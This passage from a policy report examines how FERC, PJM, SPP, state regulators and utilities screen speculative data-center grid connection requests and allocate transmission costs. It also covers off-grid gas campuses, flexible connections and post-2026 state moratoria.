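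A faster study could reduce duplicate requests or increase them. CEBA, an association of corporate energy buyers, told FERC that developers file several requests partly to find out what each site would cost and when it could have power. If they got those answers in 90 days, they could abandon the weaker sites before utilities planned around them. But they might also file at more sites because each answer would come sooner. The result probably depends on how much money a developer has to commit after it sees the estimate.

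Existing projects may avoid much of the effect of the new rules. FERC told PJM not to disrupt commercial arrangements already in place and to allow time to finish agreements that were nearly complete. That is fair to companies that negotiated under the old rules, but it gives developers a reason to sign before the new ones start.

### Who would pay for unused upgrades

A state's large-load tariff can protect customers of the utility that serves the data center but may not protect customers of a neighboring utility or cooperative that shares its transmission network. Kansas regulators made this point to FERC about their own tariff, saying its minimum payments couldn't prevent cost shifting if a region built lines for large loads that never appeared. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's area, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly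 $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

FERC proposes that PJM sign a cost recovery agreement with the utility that owns the lines and the company that buys transmission service for the data center. That company would have to provide financial security and pay a minimum contribution based on the megawatts it requested, even if the data center used less or never opened.

Suppose a supplier requests 300 MW for a data center, which would bring in $18 million a year at local rates. If the data center draws only 100 MW, the supplier pays $6 million, and rates rise for everyone else to cover the missing $12 million. If the supplier had to pay for at least 80% of its request, it would owe $14.4 million and everyone else would cover $3.6 million. These numbers are illustrative, and FERC hasn't proposed a percentage.

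The supplier is often the local utility. If it can't collect the extra $8.4 million from the data center, it may ask its state commission to let it charge its other customers. The federal agreement would then have protected the neighbors at the expense of those customers. A retail contract with a matching minimum bill would avoid that, and states decide whether to require one. FERC would let the supplier count security the data center had already posted under a retail contract, so developers wouldn't have to provide it twice.

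FERC also wants PJM to publish searchable data on how much large-load capacity is expected in each area, which upgrades the area needs and what they will cost. State regulators had complained that they couldn't tell which transmission costs came from data centers, which makes it hard to assign those costs to the right customers.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had failed to address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). FERC had said it didn't intend to change PJM's regional methods for dividing those costs. The agreements would mainly help if a data center used less power than expected. If it opened on time and used all the power it had requested, other customers could still pay part of the cost of lines built to serve it.

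### Where federal authority stops

A data center is a retail customer, which puts it under state authority, but it also needs interstate transmission, which FERC regulates. States and FERC can therefore each claim authority over part of the connection process.

DOE wanted FERC to oversee the connection of large loads to the interstate transmission system. Opponents argued that the law gives states authority over retail connections of any size, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) said it would be a "significant development" if local utilities could no longer run the process for connecting customers. It asked FERC to study the advantages and disadvantages of large-load queues run by grid operators before requiring them.

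FERC made a narrower claim than DOE. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*, FERC asserted authority over how engineers study the transmission service bought for a data center. FERC argues that the study determines which upgrades the network needs and that the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, so the study directly affects rates that only FERC can regulate.

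FERC cited two Supreme Court decisions. In 2002 the court upheld FERC's authority over transmission for retail customers who buy that service separately from their power. In 2016 it approved limiting FERC's authority over practices that affect wholesale rates to those that affect them directly. Opponents can also cite the 2016 decision to argue that a rule about connecting a retail customer affects transmission rates only indirectly.

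FERC said it didn't need to settle who controls every other part of the process. The table shows how FERC divided the main questions in the PJM order.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How to study a large load's effect on the transmission network | FERC |
| What the transmission network's users pay | FERC |
| Retail prices and contract terms, including minimum bills | States |
| Who may sell power to the data center | States |
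| Where developers can build data centers | States |
| Which power plants a state relies on | States |

State regulators therefore still oversee AEP Ohio's minimum bill, while ComEd's transmission agreements go to FERC. A developer might have to sign both kinds of contract for the same site. Even if PJM adopts everything FERC suggested, states will still decide most of what a developer must promise before its data center can buy power.

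It is less clear who decides which customers lose power first in a shortage. In a July report to FERC, PJM (2026) described a plan to let all large loads connect, on the condition that those without enough new supply might have to cut their use before other customers. PJM argued that these loads shouldn't make service less reliable for everyone else.

On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the rules for data centers that bring their own new capacity. It found that cutting power to large loads that lack matching generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The ruling could make it harder for PJM to leave such loads out of its capacity auction, because its proposal to do so relies on a similar distinction.

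A few days earlier, DOE had addressed the cost of new power plants in a rare filing at FERC, Howland reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). The department argued that continuously tracking which projects opened, shrank or were canceled could help assign that cost to the customers responsible for it. Maryland's consumer advocate had asked PJM for similar tracking.

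### The Southwest Power Pool's process

FERC could draw its suggestions from a process it had approved on 14 January 2026 for SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The process covers what SPP calls high-impact large loads, which are new or expanded sites of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. SPP said these customers often want power within months, while its older procedures assumed slow and predictable growth.

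SPP's process has a 90-day timeline and up to three studies beyond those every customer needs. The main study requires a $10,000 non-refundable fee and a $100,000 deposit. SPP requires another $200,000 if engineers need a detailed simulation of rapid electrical disturbances, and the local transmission owner can ask for $25,000 for a separate connection study.

FERC concluded that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. They probably do deter developers with little money, but they total only $335,000. In the earlier example of a connection worth $50 million, a developer that lost the entire sum would break even with a 0.7% chance of success. It could file at five sites for about $1.7 million. The deposits are therefore a much weaker deterrent than AEP Ohio's collateral, and the process would stop duplicate requests only if developers faced larger commitments later.

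SPP also has a faster study, separate from the ordinary queue, for power plants that will serve only a particular large load. The plant can be no more than two substations away from the load. This helps a developer that is serious enough to arrange its own generation, but wouldn't help a speculator that has only land.

In June 2026 FERC approved a third part, which lets a large load take power when the network has spare capacity, until enough power plants or upgrades are ready for firm service. SPP can interrupt the supply, and the arrangement lasts at most seven years. A 300 MW data center with backup generators might accept those terms to open early. This again mainly benefits projects that someone is actually building.

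After a site connects, SPP must be able to disconnect it remotely, and the site normally can't change its demand by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 300 MW data center would need 15 minutes to go from zero to full power. FERC has asked PJM to consider similar controls.

### How the grid operators answered

FERC's original deadline was 17 August, and the full 90-day extension moved it to mid-November. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counted five sets of proposed tariff changes by 19 November. In the investor newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, Gayed (2026) reported that all six operators had filed between 13 and 19 November.

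PJM, which has had no queue for large loads, proposed the largest change to its procedures. Under its plan, Fast Energization, it would study large loads and power plants together. The process would take one year instead of two and would apply readiness and financial requirements earlier to remove speculative projects (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026).

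A year is still much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a large load. PJM's reasons for combining the studies are that it also needs more power plants and that separate studies duplicate work. But speculative data centers that get past the early tests could distort the results for power plants as well as for other data centers.

CEBA opposes the plan. Its director of transmission policy, Miller (2026), argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow both new power plants and customer connections. CEBA has an interest in the outcome because it represents companies that want power quickly. The disagreement is about whether PJM can finish the joint study in a year, and PJM hasn't yet run one under these rules.

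New England's proposal is closer to FERC's outline. It would apply to sites of at least 50 MW from 1 June 2027 and require a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Customers that accept interruptible service would have to cut some or all of their use when power prices rise above $250 per megawatt-hour. The fee and deposit total $200,000, less than Dominion charges for its engineering study, so they are unlikely to deter a well-funded developer on their own.

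Other grid operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs, Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

States and clean energy groups had already opposed a separate MISO plan to fast-track studies of large loads paired with generation. They said it lacked protections for ratepayers and favored utilities that own power plants over independent power companies, according to Howland (2026), in *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*. If only paired projects get the faster study, a utility that already serves the data center has an advantage over an independent company that may be able to build the same plant.

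Responses to the November filings are due by 15 December 2026, according to RMI. FERC can accept the proposals, reject parts of them, as it did with PJM's plan in October, or impose its own terms. Outside SPP's territory, the changes FERC sought in June are therefore too recent to explain the drops in requests that utilities such as AEP Ohio have reported.

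## Do the tests remove speculative projects without shutting out real ones?

The tests work if fewer requests come from projects that are never built, few real projects drop out, and load forecasts are closer to the power data centers later use. Utilities and grid operators have published some evidence on requests and forecasts, but nobody appears to have counted the real projects that dropped out.

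Most of the evidence on requests shows how much queues have shrunk, as AEP Ohio's did under its tariff and Exelon's did when it tightened its standards. The share of remaining projects that eventually open would be a more useful measure, but it will take years to learn because none of the projects in AEP Ohio's 2025 study can have power before late 2031.

PJM has compared forecast and actual data center load only once, for July 2025, and found that data centers used 8% more than forecast. The comparison doesn't test PJM's separation of firm from non-firm projects, which began with its January 2026 forecast. In January 2026, Energy Central quoted an analysis that called the uncertainty about data center load unprecedented and questioned what an auction based on such forecasts means.

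There is less doubt that the queues were too long. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, told analysts in November 2026 that the queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation by developers (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra benefits from high demand for power, so Burke had some reason to exaggerate the queues instead. But even when everyone agrees that a queue is too long, they still have to decide which projects should leave it.

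### Why a shorter queue is weak evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that two utilities each have 10 GW of requests, of which 2 GW would become data centers. Each utility introduces a test.

| | Accurate test | Inaccurate test |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative requests removed | 7.5 GW | 6.5 GW |
| Real projects removed | 0 GW | 1 GW |
| Requests left in the queue | 2.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Share of the remaining queue that is real | 80% | 40% |

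Both utilities could report cutting their queues by 75%, but the one with the inaccurate test has lost half its real demand, and most of the projects left in its queue will never open.

To tell whether the removed projects were speculative or real, someone would have to follow them for several years and find out whether any opened, and where. Outsiders can't do this while utilities keep developers' names confidential. ERCOT's audit should show how many projects failed its checks, but not how many of those would have opened if ERCOT had let them continue.

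A lost project is also hard to define. If a developer leaves AEP Ohio's queue and builds the same campus in Indiana, Ohio has lost a data center but the country hasn't. If the developer had preferred Indiana all along, the tariff only removed a duplicate request. If the developer builds its own gas plant in Ohio, the data center still opens, but AEP Ohio's queue shrinks by as much as it would if a land speculator had given up.

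Real projects can also go ahead but open late. BloombergNEF estimated that Texas's pause put 20% of the US data center pipeline at risk of delay, and that the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). BloombergNEF also said the governor's order could delay 49.8 GW of projects. If that is the same 20%, the whole pipeline is about 250 GW. BloombergNEF made the estimate within days of the order, so it is a forecast rather than a count of projects that opened late.

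### Do money tests favor wealthy companies?

A developer's ability to post a large deposit or collateral depends on its wealth as well as on how ready its project is.

AEP Ohio's collateral terms might remove a project that is more likely to open than one they let through. This could happen if a new company had land, permits and a signed tenant for a 300 MW data center, while a hyperscaler requested the same amount of power nearby for a site it would probably never use. The new company would have to post about $112 million in collateral. Borrowing that at 12% interest for four years would cost roughly $54 million, more than the $50 million that a connection was worth in the earlier example. The hyperscaler could probably qualify for an exemption and post nothing.

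A smaller deposit reduces this problem. Borrowing $15 million for a deposit on the same terms would cost about $7 million, which a company with a signed tenant could probably afford. But a deposit that small may not deter a hyperscaler.

One reply is that collateral also protects other customers. A company that can't arrange $112 million in collateral might not be able to pay its minimum charges if its tenant left, even if its project was ready at the start. The hyperscaler also takes a financial risk, since it would owe about $224 million in minimum charges over the contract. And a new company could rely on the credit of a sponsor that signs alongside it. A sponsor that accepts that liability has presumably looked closely at the project.

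Utilities could also reduce wealthy developers' advantage by refunding part of the deposit at each construction milestone, or by requiring a smaller deposit from developers that already have permits and a binding lease. Either change would leave other customers less protected if a project failed.

### Projects that pass and still fail

A well-financed project can still have permit problems, as Oracle's New Mexico campus did, or lose a tenant. An opinion piece in Heatmap argues that data center owners should worry about tenants leaving because many may have to buy several expensive generations of AI chips during a single lease. A signed lease is good evidence of demand today but weaker evidence that the tenant will still want the space in ten years.

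A data center can also open and use much less power than it reserved. Suppose one in AEP Ohio's territory reserves 300 MW and never draws more than 120 MW. Under its minimum bill, AEP Ohio would charge the data center for 255 MW of transmission, which protects other customers from much of the cost of the wires. But PJM usually assumes a data center will use 70% of the power it reserves, so its forecast would have included 210 MW. Customers across the region might then have paid for 90 MW of capacity that nobody needed, and they wouldn't get that money back through the minimum bill.

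Financial terms are therefore better at making a developer pay for a failed project than at preventing the failure. The utility could also take back capacity that a customer still hasn't used several years after opening. That would free it for others, but a customer that had paid a minimum bill for it would have good reason to object.

### Utilities' interest in building more

Utilities run most of these tests, even though they earn a return on what they build. Strong contracts can make this conflict of interest worse. A utility that would have to fight its state commission to recover the cost of an unused substation has a reason to check whether the data center is real. It has less reason to check when a minimum bill and good collateral secure its income whether or not the data center uses any power.

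That may be acceptable if the developer covers the cost, but regulators need to see the terms to know whether it does. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026), David Pomerantz, a critic of the utility industry, argues that regulators often can't rely on a utility's assurances. He says Alabama Power told the public that its data center contracts would protect other customers but redacted every key term and number in the contracts it filed. The utility also proposed a rule under which future contracts would take effect after 45 days unless regulators rejected them.

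Some utilities' investors are interested in a structure called a GenCo, which Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes using a note from Bank of America Securities. It works as follows:

1. An affiliate of the utility builds and finances power plants for one customer, often a data center.
2. The affiliate sells the electricity to the utility under a long-term contract.
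3. The utility sells it on to the customer.

When a utility's affiliate, called a GenCo, finances the power plants for a data center, ordinary customers shouldn't have to pay for them if the data center disappears, and the utility's shareholders still get a new investment. How well this works would depend on the contract between the GenCo and the utility. If the utility had to keep buying electricity after the data center left, it might ask its other customers to cover the cost. The arrangement also doesn't address the cost of transmission lines, and the GenCo's owners would still profit from taking on more projects.

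### Do strict terms push developers off the grid?

A developer that dislikes a utility's terms, or the wait for a connection, can build its own power plant. In August 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had bought a site in Pecos County, Texas, for its first off-grid data center campus, according to Thomas (2026) in *Scoop*, from the market research firm Cleanview. The site, GW Ranch, has a permit for 35 gas turbines with a combined maximum rating of 7.65 GW, though the permit describes a normal output of 5 GW. Amazon had filed permits for three data center buildings, and satellite images from July showed workers clearing the land.

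Microsoft is planning a campus about 30 miles to the west. Thomas puts its gas supply at 2 GW, while Chevron (2026), which is developing the gas plant, expects to build about 2.67 GW in phases. Microsoft will buy the power under a 20-year agreement. Lee (2026) reports in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* that the plant would not initially connect to the grid.

These projects are better evidence that developers build off the grid because of long waits than because of strict contracts. Amazon said its campus was "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow". If it mainly wanted to avoid a utility's contract terms, it would have less reason to plan to join the grid later. The Texas pause can't explain the choice of on-site gas either, because the state approved the plant's air permit in January 2026, seven months before the governor's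 order.

Pomerantz also blames slow connections. He cites waits of five to seven years for large data centers and says their owners care most about speed. If he is right, tests could keep some real projects on the grid by removing speculative requests that delay them. But tests could also push real projects off the grid if utilities add months of paperwork without connecting anyone sooner.

How many developers will leave is uncertain. Cleanview counts 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, totaling about 90 GW. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks only 12 projects that would rely mainly on on-site power, totaling 10.6 GW. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that much of the off-grid capacity in optimistic forecasts won't be built. Developers can announce a speculative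 gas plant as easily as a speculative data center, though they have to spend significant money to reserve turbines.

Off-grid power also has a poor early reliability record. Axios reported that an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators when wildfire smoke had already made the air unhealthy. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

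A data center without a grid connection needs enough spare equipment to keep running when a turbine fails, which makes reliability expensive. A 300 MW data center can run on six 50 MW turbines, but with two spares it has to buy eight, a third more than it normally uses. Plants on the grid can share their spare capacity among millions of customers. Part of the gap between GW Ranch's 7.65 GW rating and its 5 GW output is probably this kind of reserve.

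When a data center moves off the grid, other customers don't have to pay for a substation that no one uses, but they also lose a large customer that could have shared the cost of the existing network. Pomerantz cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the off-grid gas plants planned for data centers would raise the US power sector's emissions by 20% to 33% if companies built all of them. He would offer data centers faster grid access in exchange for terms that benefit other customers.

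Data centers that start off the grid may still request a connection later. xAI's Colossus 1 first ran on mobile gas turbines and is now on the grid. If Amazon also connects GW Ranch, Texas will still have to plan for several gigawatts of demand there, but by then ERCOT should be able to see how much power the campus actually uses.

### Flexible connection

Data centers can also get power sooner by agreeing to cut their use when the grid is under strain, an arrangement called a flexible connection.

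Suppose a 300 MW data center wants to connect to a line that can carry another 300 MW except during the 60 busiest hours of the year, when it can carry only another 200 MW. The data center might wait years for a new line to get an ordinary connection, but with a flexible one it could open now and cut its grid use by 100 MW during those 60 hours. It would give up 6,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of what it would use in a year at full power. It could make the cuts by postponing computing work, moving it to another site, or running on batteries or backup generators.

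*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that utilities and developers have begun to negotiate deals that connect data centers sooner if they agree to cut their power use when asked, but are still looking for common operating guidelines. A contract would need to settle how much warning the data center gets, how many hours a year it can be asked to cut its use, and what it owes if it refuses. Engineers can't safely decide against building a new power line unless they know the data center will make those cuts.

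If a data center can be flexible about its power use, the utility may be able to connect it without first building a new line. Other customers then have less to pay for if the data center never opens.

But agreeing to be flexible doesn't prove that a project is real. A land speculator can promise to cut 100 MW of power it will never use, and the promise costs nothing until the site opens. Offering a faster connection could even attract more speculative requests. In the earlier example with a $15 million deposit, a developer needed about a 23% chance of success to justify a request. If a faster connection raised the value of success from $50 million to $80 million, the developer would need only about 16%.

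A utility could get more evidence that a project is real by requiring the developer to install batteries or remote controls before a set date. Without that requirement, it would still need to check whether the developer has land, money and a customer.

### Political risk after the midterms

A project that passes every test may still be in a state that stops approving data centers. Orennia estimated that 191 GW faced new risk after the November 2026 elections. Cleanview, which explained its method, gave a lower estimate. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) counted 158.6 GW in nine states where the governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause.

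Texas, Ohio and Georgia dominate Cleanview's count, as they do Orennia's:

| State | Planned capacity | What the governor-elect has proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | A moratorium until the state passes new laws |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A moratorium until data centers meet conditions on labor, energy and costs |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction |

Neither estimate is a forecast of cancellations. Some of the capacity is speculative and would never have opened anyway. The candidates mostly promised pauses while they write new rules, and in Texas and Ohio they may need Republican legislators to agree. Their promises also focused on new construction, so Thomas considers the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide less exposed.

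The effect would therefore appear mainly after 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen 2026, for SemiAnalysis) found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 leading states in 2027 was already under construction. It expected another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of it not yet started, and called a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to the buildout. Thomas reports that Abbott expanded the Texas pause in September and that it covers state permits as well as grid approvals. Some reports of a permit freeze in the autumn may have been describing this expansion.

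New York has imposed the country's first statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Generating power on site may not help a developer avoid such measures, because a gas plant needs an air permit and governors often control the offices that issue those permits.

A moratorium is much less selective than a deposit or a site inspection because it delays a data center with a tenant and a finished building design as well as a speculator with only an option on some land. Waiting probably costs the speculator less. Delays can also affect other customers. In August, Texas regulators and industry experts warned that holding up data centers and major transmission lines could lead to rolling blackouts and hurt other industries that need power, according to *Texas’ data center, transmission line pauses could be risky* (Cobler,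 2026).

### What a slowdown would mean for utilities

Wilden reported that analysts and people in the industry think a slowdown could raise the risks for utilities. A utility's losses would depend on what it had already built and whether its contracts, like Dominion's construction letters, require developers to repay its spending.

Unlike an ordinary cancellation, a delay caused by a state moratorium may not be the developer's fault. A long moratorium could leave even a well-prepared developer owing AEP Ohio for a delayed project's construction costs, unless its contract excuses delays caused by the government. If the contract does excuse them, other customers could have to pay those costs.

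A slowdown across the industry would be harder to manage than one failed project. If many developers stopped at once, there might be no other data center to take over an unused connection. Guarantees could also lose value just when utilities needed them, because the same slowdown might put the companies behind them in financial trouble.

Long transmission lines are the riskiest investments because utilities are still recovering their cost long after a data center's contract ends. Power plants are somewhat safer, although their electricity would probably sell for less if demand fell across the region.

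State commissions would then have to decide whether utilities had been reasonable to build. A utility that started a line in 2024 could argue that it held signed contracts and had no warning of a moratorium. That argument will be harder to make for a line started after the 2026 elections.
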